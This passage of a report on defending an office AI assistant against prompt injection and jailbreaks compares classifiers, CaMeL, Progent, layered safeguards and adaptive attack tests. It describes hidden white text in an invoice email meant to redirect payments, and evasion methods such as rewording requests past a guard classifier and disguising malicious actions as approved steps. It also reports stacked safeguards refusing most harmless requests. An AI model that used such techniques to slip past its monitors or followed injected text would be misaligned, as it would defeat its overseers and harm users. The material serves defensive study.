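|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to their own exchange classifier (from 150 to 3.5). The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. Some of the reduction comes from newer classifier models and better engineering rather than from the two-stage design.

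The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from running the system alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But in their own comparison of the two designs, the older one refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design probably accounts for little of the drop from 0.38%.

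Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours looking for a single strategy that would get the final system to give harmful answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. A strategy that got harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and the testers found one after 30 hours. The headline claim that they found no universal jailbreak refers to strategies that work on all eight questions, so it would still hold if an attacker got detailed answers to six.

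There is only weak evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate for two classifiers in sequence they would find 1.7 on average, which is hardly different. Even at the older design's rate, the average would be 3.7, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks against the two classifiers in sequence, with much effort and automated tools. The paper does establish a large saving in computation with no visible loss of robustness.

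None of this would protect the company from the Harlow email, because the email has nothing to do with weapons. A developer could train similar classifiers to detect injected instructions, but those classifiers would still be judging text.

### Limiting what the system can do

Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection to the older problem of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved it by fixing the command's structure before inserting the text, rather than by better detecting malicious text. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so for an agent the separation has to come from outside the model.

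CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models and an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the Harlow invoice it might look like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Harlow Paper", date="today")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract account and amount", email)
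send_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account and amount. The interpreter then runs the program line by line. The white text reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a fourth line that forwards invoices.

It can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, so the interpreter labels every value with its origin and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. A policy might block payment to any account number taken from an email unless it matches the company's supplier list.

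Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers showed the system can leak information indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker triggers on purpose. CaMeL's interpreter also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a program that lacks a required approval may do a lot of work before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an addition that checks the whole program before it runs.

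Progent, which Shi and colleagues developed, is easier to add to an existing agent because it only places a check between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a proposed policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

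$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A logic solver, a program that can settle such questions exactly, checks this condition. If the white text causes the policy-writing model to allow outgoing mail, the new policy permits something the old one didn't, and the change has to wait for approval. The company can also set fixed rules that no later policy can loosen, such as a cap on payments.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every widening of the policy. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, and only 6% of changes needed approval. Progent also cut attack success with Claude Sonnet 4, a well-trained model, from 6.8% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's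 tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

In figures collected by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs tool descriptions that specify the format of the results, and treats writing them as a modest, one-time job.

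The drawback is much greater with small models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran both defences on 15 publicly downloadable models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights and compared them with their own design, also called CapLite.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
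| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and Progent both enforce something a model has written, a program in CaMeL's case and a policy in Progent's. CaMeL's programs often failed to run, in up to 68% of cases on one model, so the user's task wasn't completed but the attacker gained nothing. A poorly written Progent policy, however, could let an attack through, and this happened on 14 of the 15 models. Among the models tested, using a bigger one didn't help. In one family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest.

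CapLite uses ordinary code instead of model-written rules. The code allows an action only if the user's own request states the recipient, amount and any similar detail. The employee who asked for the Harlow invoice to be paid would have to type or confirm the account number and the sum. This is safe but removes much of the reason for having an assistant. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover the wording of messages the assistant sends.

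Limiting an AI system's actions is not always better than detecting attacks, because the limits can also stop the system from completing its tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares several defences on newly written attack cases. Without any defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL, which limits actions, reduced this to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which looks for injected instructions in the text, reduced it to 7.5% and completed 90%. The percentages suggest about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks. A company might reasonably choose PromptArmor for drafting replies and a much stricter defence for payments.

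All these results come from attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues tried one that did, in a preliminary study from June 2026 which has not been peer reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds such security tools, and they tested only Progent, on one small model (Qwen2.5-7B) with eight user tasks in each of three settings. Their attack disguised the malicious action as a necessary, already approved step to try to get the policy-writing model to allow it.

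Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the attack was adapted. The adapted attack may have been weak, as Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. Excluding one setting where no attack succeeded even without a defence raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27% with Progent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, or attacks optimised automatically with access to the model's weights.

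### Which layer covers which threat

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured the coverage of different defences by sending the same 17 attack requests to four versions of a small test service. The first had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which blocks eight suspicious phrase patterns. The third had only usage limits, which capped answer length, permitted a single model and allowed at most five requests per second. The fourth had both the refusal filter and the usage limits, plus a login for the list of tools and a filter that removes passwords and personal data. A "finding" is one response that shows a weakness.

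| Threat | No defences | Refusal filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system's standing instructions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

In the totals of 40, 25, 6 and 0, the 25 and the 6 come from two separate defences, each used alone, so the sequence doesn't show the effect of adding one defence after another. The 6 also overstates the protection that usage limits give, because they can't recognise a jailbreak. The service turned many of the probes away before they could do anything because they arrived in quick succession from one address. An attacker who waited between requests would have got through.

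Chu presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Maiorano's results are consistent with this, since the rate limits stopped attacks without detecting them. But the results also mean that a company could relax a rate limit for busy users and expose a data leak that nobody knew about.

Paraphrasing the attacks removed much of the remaining protection. Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword a larger set of 60 attacks, five times each, and sent them slowly enough to stay under the rate limit. The refusal filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks but only 5% of the reworded ones. It also blocked two of the eight original attempts to extract the standing instructions (25%) and none of the reworded ones. The version with all defences did no better, because its additional protections don't block chat requests. Usage limits resist paraphrasing, as Maiorano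 remarks, but only because they blocked none of the attacks in either form.

Most of the test services were not real models but stand-ins that echo text. Block rates were identical with Gemini behind the filter, but this was a single configuration. The zero in the last column applies only to the 17 original probes.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports which layer, if any, stopped each of 900 attacks on real agents. The models refused 50% of the attacks and abandoned another 14% partway through. The agent software blocked 9%, using measures such as lists of permitted commands and protected files, and the remaining 27% succeeded. Han designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so these shares don't predict how often real attacks succeed.

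They do show that the layers affect one another. One of the three agent programs marked incoming messages with a warning that the sender was untrusted, and models refused 69% of attacks there, compared with 35% and 46% in the other two. The 9% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the agent software could block only attacks that the models had already agreed to carry out. It stopped 82 of those 325 attacks, or about a quarter. Attacks that get past earlier layers may be harder to stop than the average attack.

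## How much protection the layers give together

Several layers work well together if each one catches what the others miss, and the usual argument for stacking layers assumes that they do. Suppose the office assistant has an input classifier that misses one malicious email in ten, and the company buys a second one from another supplier with the same miss rate. If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, the second catches nine-tenths of the malicious emails that the first misses, and only one in a hundred gets past both. The chance that two independent layers with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ both fail is $p_1p_2$. Seven independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through one in ten million.

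The product is correct only if the failures are unrelated. Give each layer a score of 1 for an attack it misses and 0 for an attack it stops. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both layers fail, minus $p_1p_2$. Each score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation $\rho$. The chance that both layers fail is therefore

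$$P_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$, the square root is 0.09. If $\rho = 0$, a fraction 0.01 of malicious emails gets past both classifiers, which matches the simple argument. If $\rho = 0.5$, the fraction is $0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055$, more than five times as many. The second classifier misses 10% of all malicious emails, but 55% of those that got past the first. If $\rho = 1$, it misses every email that the first one misses, so it adds no protection.

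A low correlation doesn't always mean that two layers protect well together, because layers with very different failure rates can't have a high one. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 20%, $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.46, and at that value the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses.

### Why separately built components fail together

Engineers first studied this problem in programs that had to be extremely reliable. They had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that a bug in one would not appear in the others. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report that the versions in experiments failed together far more often than that. The combined systems were still much more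 reliable on average than single versions.

One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini apply this to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that detector A misses a particular attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the same for detector B. Suppose that on any particular attack the two detectors fail independently. The chance that both miss the next, unknown attack is still

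$$P_{AB} = Q_AQ_B + \operatorname{cov}\big(\theta_A(x),\theta_B(x)\big)$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are their average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 80% of the malicious emails sent to the company are plain and 20% are disguised (these numbers are invented). Each classifier misses 2% of the plain emails and 42% of the disguised ones, an average of 10%. The fraction of emails that both classifiers miss is $0.8 \times 0.02^2 + 0.2 \times 0.42^2 \approx 0.036$, over three times the 0.01 expected if their misses were independent, even though neither classifier influences the other.

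If the second classifier instead missed 12% of the plain emails and only 2% of the disguised ones, its average would also be 10%, but the pair would miss only about 0.36% of emails, less than if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Strigini call this *tailored diversity*, meaning that each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, because detectors with different strengths can have the same average, as the two versions of the second classifier do here.

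Attackers also choose which attacks to send. If they learn that disguises work and stop sending plain emails, the two similar classifiers together miss 17.6% of the attacks, compared with 0.8% for the complementary pair.

### Seven safeguards, attacked separately and together

Advice to stack safeguards around language models was common well before anyone had measured whether they fail together. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published measurements for seven safeguards on two models that anyone can download, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The safeguards were:

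- a *likelihood filter*, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- an *odd-token filter*, which looks for unusual fragments of text
- a guard classifier with 8 billion weights, which checks both requests and answers
- two probes, one reading an early layer of the model's network and one a middle layer
- a *refusal prompt*, a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a *scrambling vote*, which garbles several copies of a request, has the model answer each, and returns an answer from the majority

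Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Their main attack was a genetic search, which put framing sentences in front of each request, kept the combinations that worked best and recombined them over 30 generations. They ran the search against each safeguard separately and let it take that safeguard into account. They did this three times for all 100 requests, making 300 attempts per safeguard.

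They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- *Co-vulnerability* is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker can write a different prompt for each.
- *Co-failure* is whether the same prompt gets past both. The formula for $P_{12}$ is about co-failure.
- The *residual* is how often attacks succeed against the whole assembled stack, which is what a company actually faces.

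None of these determines the others. An attacker might get a forged invoice past a filter with one wording and past a guard classifier with another, while no single wording gets past both. Safeguards also work differently in combination than alone, because one that rewrites the prompt changes what the next one receives.

These are the results for Vicuna, including a second attack in which another language model read each reply and rewrote its own prompt:

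| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeded | Language-model attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Scrambling vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
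| All except the guard | 57% | not reported | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | not reported | 83% |

Without the guard classifier, the six-layer stack let through 57.3% of the genetic attacks, compared with 64.7% for its best single layer, the scrambling vote. When the layers were tested separately, all six failed on the same 47.3% of requests, so the other five layers helped less than half as much as those tests suggested. Multiplying the six failure rates would give about 14%, which is far too low, mainly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none let through fewer attacks than the stronger member of the pair did alone.

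With the guard classifier included, the full stack let through seven of 300 attempts (2.3%), compared with nine (3.0%) for the guard alone. This difference could easily be chance.

The other six layers had a much clearer effect on false refusals. The guard alone failed to answer 26 of 100 harmless requests, and the full stack failed to answer 83. Of those 83, at least one safeguard refused 60 when running alone. The other 23 went unanswered only with the full stack, apparently because the refusal prompt and the scrambling vote both change what the model writes and together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

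The 83% was measured on harmless requests from a benchmark that pairs each of them with a harmful one, so they resemble attacks more than ordinary office work does. The figure therefore doesn't show how often such a stack would refuse staff requests, and it isn't comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic. The benchmark results do show how badly a threshold can transfer. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but at the same setting it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

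The language-model attack raised the guard classifier's failure rate from 3% to 19%, although it tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The genetic search left the harmful request intact among the framing sentences, and the guard usually recognised it. The language model reworded the request until it looked harmless.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81% of these attempts. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard added little or no measurable protection against this attack. The refusal prompt, which had not helped against the genetic search, cut successes to 7%. A company that chose its layers using only the genetic search results would have kept the guard and probably dropped the refusal prompt.

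### Whether the safeguards share a flaw

All seven safeguards surround the same model, so a weakness in that model might undermine several of them at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected to find this, and their co-vulnerability results seem to support it at first, since the fifteen pairs without the guard have correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

However, they had also run the genetic search three times against the model with no safeguards. The correlation between the successes in any two of these runs averaged 0.62. Since there were no safeguards, this baseline reflects how repeatable the attack is and some inconsistency in the grading, rather than anything that safeguards share. The two probes, the most strongly correlated pair of safeguards, exceeded the baseline by only 0.026, while the three correlations averaged to produce it ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. With the language-model attack, the baseline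 was about 0.30, and again no pair was clearly above it.

The requests also differ in difficulty, as in Littlewood and Strigini's equation. Some are easy to get answered whatever safeguards surround the model, and others are hard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded on the undefended model, the average correlation among those fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the safeguards have a common flaw, though it doesn't prove that they have none or that they are independent.

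The co-failure results are also easy to misread because they combine a layer's effect with the model's own behaviour. On 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and the model's own answers came through unchanged. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those prompts would have failed without it. A tester has to run the same prompts without a layer to find out what it contributes.

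The study is weaker evidence about current frontier systems, because both models are small and date from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as their main target because attacks on it often succeed, since a correlation between failures can't be measured without failures. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the genetic search succeeded only 15% of the time with no safeguards, and the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too much for a usable baseline. The full stack let through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request. Frontier models behind strong classifiers fail even less often, so this method would reveal little about how their layers' failures are related.

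One result held on both models. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, more than the 1.3% predicted from separate tests and the 5.3% let through by its best single layer. But both models had the same seven safeguards, and all the attacks were single-message jailbreaks. The study didn't cover prompt injection, which is the main threat to the office assistant.

### Combining different kinds of layer

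*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, preprint, October 2026) comes closer to the assistant's situation. It studied layers that check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which the layers should block.

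The rules missed 13.4% of these and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If they failed independently, about 1.4% would get past both, which is close to the actual 1.3%, or seven actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss only 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The formula for $P_{12}$ gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges.

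Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of attacks that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. The rules and one judge together were equivalent to about two independent layers.

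Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek paired with one from OpenAI gave about 1.3 layers of protection, much like two judges from Anthropic. Training two judges from one base model with different random seeds helps even less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between such judges, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

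A layer's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much protection it will add. Yang found that each group of three judges failed to stop between 19 and 32 harmful actions. Adding the rules stopped 17 to 28 of these, while adding a fourth judge stopped at most 13. When Yang gave the rules extra patterns for cloud services, the rules missed 20% fewer actions on their own, but the stack as a whole stopped no more than before because the judges had already caught every action that the new patterns caught.

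These counts treat a judge's request for human review as a failure to stop the action. One judge asked for review in 47 of the 560 cases, so its miss rate depends on whether someone reads those requests. The rate is 1.4% if someone does and 9.8% if nobody does, for example because alerts go to an unread mailbox.

Yang's results don't establish that rules and judges are independent, and the tests designed to show it were inconclusive. The evaluation also had no attacker trying to get past the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services, an area the rules covered poorly. On another research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most of the cases, and pairing rules with a judge came only about halfway to independence.

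For the office assistant, checking each payment against the company's list of suppliers should complement a classifier better than a second classifier would, because the check doesn't depend on how the email is worded. This is an extrapolation, as Yang tested only rules that match text and no permission checks.

### When another layer is worth its cost

Correlated layers can still be useful. A second layer reduces the attack success rate by $p_1 - P_{12}$, which is positive whenever it stops anything that the first one misses. With the two classifiers at $\rho = 0.5$, adding the second reduces the share of attack emails that succeed from 10% to 5.5%. Independent classifiers would reduce it to 1%, but the second classifier still stops nearly half of the attacks that get past the first.

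Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, are more positive about stacking defences than Alotaibi and Ahmed. They evaluated 19 jailbreak methods and 15 defences, and report that no single defence was best everywhere but that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. Part of the difference is that Luo and Han discarded defences that damaged the model's answers too much, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed switched on all seven of theirs. Luo and Han also measured usefulness by how well models answered normal instructions, which are less likely to set off a filter than harmless requests that resemble attacks.

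Good results against existing attacks can give false confidence. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pipeline that stopped every standard attack in one test failed 71% of the time against an attack aimed at its layers.

A company can compare the benefit of another layer with its cost. Suppose it faces $a$ attacks a month and each success costs $h$. It also handles $b$ harmless requests, of which the new layer wrongly refuses an additional share $\Delta f$, at a cost of $c$ each. If running the layer costs $k$ a month, it pays for itself when

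$$a\,(p_1 - P_{12})\,h > b\,\Delta f\,c + k$$

In this invented example, the company receives 200 malicious emails a month, and a payment cap limits the loss from each successful attack to $200. The second classifier refuses an extra 1% of the 20,000 harmless requests made each month. Each refusal wastes $5 of staff time, so these refusals cost $1,000 a month. The classifier's running cost is small enough to ignore.

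| Correlation between classifiers | Both miss | Attacks the second one stops each month | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18 | $3,600 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9 | $1,800 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.8 | $360 |

The second classifier is worth buying at a correlation of 0.5 but not at 0.9, and it breaks even at about 0.72. The supplier's figure for the classifier alone is 10% at every correlation, so someone has to measure $P_{12}$ on the assembled system. The calculation assumes that attackers send the same emails whatever the defence. If they find a wording that gets past both classifiers and send it 200 times, the second classifier may save nothing.

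A new layer adds false refusals only when it refuses harmless requests that the existing layers would accept. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests, the seven safeguards often refused the same harmless requests. Together they refused 60% of all harmless requests, compared with the 81% expected if their mistakes had been independent. A layer that judges text very differently from the existing ones may therefore catch more attacks but also add more false refusals.

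Blocking an email only if both classifiers flag it limits false refusals. But an attacker then needs to fool only one of them, and at $\rho = 0.5$ the share of malicious emails that get through rises to 14.5%, higher than with either classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system has the same weakness in principle.

The value of a second classifier also depends on how much damage the assistant can do. If the company raised the payment cap from $200 to $2,000, the classifier would avoid up to $3,600 of losses a month even at a correlation of 0.9, and would be worth the $1,000 it costs in false refusals. At the current $200 cap, the company can do without it.

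## Testing defences against attackers who adapt, and repairing what fails

The supplier of that second classifier measured its 10% miss rate on one collection of malicious emails, most of them probably copies of attacks already used or published. The rate therefore describes how the classifier would have done against past attackers, and is a poor guide to how it will do once new attackers can get hold of it and test their emails on it before sending them.

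Let $s(x)$ be 1 if attack $x$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. A fixed test runs $n$ prepared attacks and reports the share that succeed:

$$S_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

In an adaptive test, the attacker gets up to $B$ attempts at each of $m$ tasks and chooses each attempt after seeing how the earlier ones went. A task counts as lost if any attempt works:

$$S_{\text{adaptive}}(B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k \le B} s(x_{j,k})$$

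The adaptive rate can only rise as $B$ grows, so it means little unless the tester also reports the budget. The fixed rate is also flawed because developers can see the prepared attacks. They may train on these attacks or keep adjusting a defence until it passes, so the score improves much more than the defence does.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections by attacking each with methods adapted to it. Most of these defences were originally claimed to reduce attack success to near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used automated search, attacker models that learned from their own successes, and a contest with over 500 human participants.

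| Kind of defence | Number tested | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions that keep the model to its task or discourage harmful answers | 3 | Over 95% on each |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | Over 90% on three, 71% on the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 2 | All on one, 95% on the other |

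Two of the instruction-based defences had let through as little as 1% of the prepared attacks in AgentDojo. On the same benchmark, attack success against one of the trained models rose from 2% to 96%. Keeping checks hidden also helped less than their designers had hoped. One hidden check failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it.

On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers 100%. The human figure means that at least one person in a large group succeeded in each case, so it doesn't show that a typical tester beats a good program. But a company relying only on automated tests would have missed working attacks.

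These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues reused each defence's original test where they could. The attacker also had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, saw the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the office assistant would not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

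All 12 defences also depend on how a model reads or reacts to text. None of them is a payment cap or a fixed limit on which tools an agent may use, so the results are not evidence that such limits fail. (Attackers can adapt to those too, by looking for harm that the rules permit.)

### How long a defence holds out

If an attacker with ample resources gets past nearly every defence of this kind, testers need a measure that still separates good defences from bad ones. One candidate is how much work an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, counts the hours its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that the focus is on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so one lucky answer is of little use.

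AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Specialists broke the earlier system in 10 minutes but needed over seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of defence, such as real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

However, the specialists spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new one, so some of the 40-fold difference may come from blocking a known jailbreak. Blocking public jailbreaks is still useful, because unskilled attackers depend on them.

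Progress was also much slower outside biology. AISI found that experts needed far more time to jailbreak the same model for biological requests than for other harmful ones, partly because some developers build monitoring models for only one category. Some models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. A buyer of the office assistant therefore can't infer much about forged invoices from a supplier's figure for biological weapons.

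AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of that report, and it found more in 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6. It reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These are cyber results, so they don't show that biological safeguards have got weaker since the seven-hour test.

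FAR.AI measures attackers' effort in dollars. It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal attack at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which it takes to mean that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

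If the failed search cost $14,200, the bound is a little too strong. By the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule, that failure is compatible with an average cost of about a third as much, or $4,700, which is still around 80 times the figure for Grok. The bound also applies only to attacks assembled from public techniques. AISI's specialists, who invent their own, had broken GPT-5.6 repeatedly before launch. OpenAI fixed the attacks they reported, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the measured effort depends on who is searching.

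An average time also conceals luck. Suppose a jailbreak takes seven hours to find on average, and an attacker is equally likely to find it in any hour of searching. The chance of finding it within $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/7}$$

A single attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding in the first hour. If 20 attackers search independently for one hour each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. AISI's seven hours is the result of one test rather than an average. Under the same assumption, that result is compatible with averages from about two hours to 280 hours.

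Only the first attacker has to spend seven hours developing the jailbreak. Once someone publishes or sells it, the next attacker may need no more than the 10 minutes that AISI's specialists spent on the earlier system.

Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI used random combinations, with no human steering, to find 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini.

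Machine time can also be much cheaper than an expert's. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, or about $11 an hour. The test involved hacking a network rather than jailbreaking a model, and AISI made it easier by disabling the model's safeguards and having no human defenders. An accidental misconfiguration also helped the model. But a defence that holds because few people have the time to break it will protect less as machines do that work more cheaply.

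### A test programme for the office assistant

A test programme should find out whether the company meets the limits it has set on unapproved payments, detection time and recovery time.

Before release, the company hires testers and tells them how every layer works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The testers get a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy bank account. They may send it email, put files in its shared folder and use a stolen key. The company sets their budget in advance, at perhaps 80 hours of specialist time plus an automated search, so that it can compare the results with those of later versions. It also runs a few hundred ordinary office requests and counts how many the assistant refuses or gets wrong.

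In one of these tests, the tester should bypass the model and write its output by hand, as if an attacker had complete control of the model, then try to get more than $2,000 out of the account. This takes little effort because nobody has to find a working injection first. The result also stays valid longer than the result of a jailbreak test, since it doesn't depend on how good attackers are at manipulating the current model.

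An attack should count as successful only if money or a file reached the attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as automatic graders make mistakes and that attacks can fool them, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. The dummy account makes payments easy to check, but someone may still have to read the transcripts to check for leaked information.

The company repeats part of this testing after each change, such as a new model from the supplier, a new tool, an edited standing instruction or a looser payment rule. Software can rerun every attack that ever worked, along with the office requests and the hand-written outputs, within an hour or so. A fixed set of attacks is appropriate here because the aim is to find out whether an old weakness has returned. A new model or tool also needs some new testing by people.

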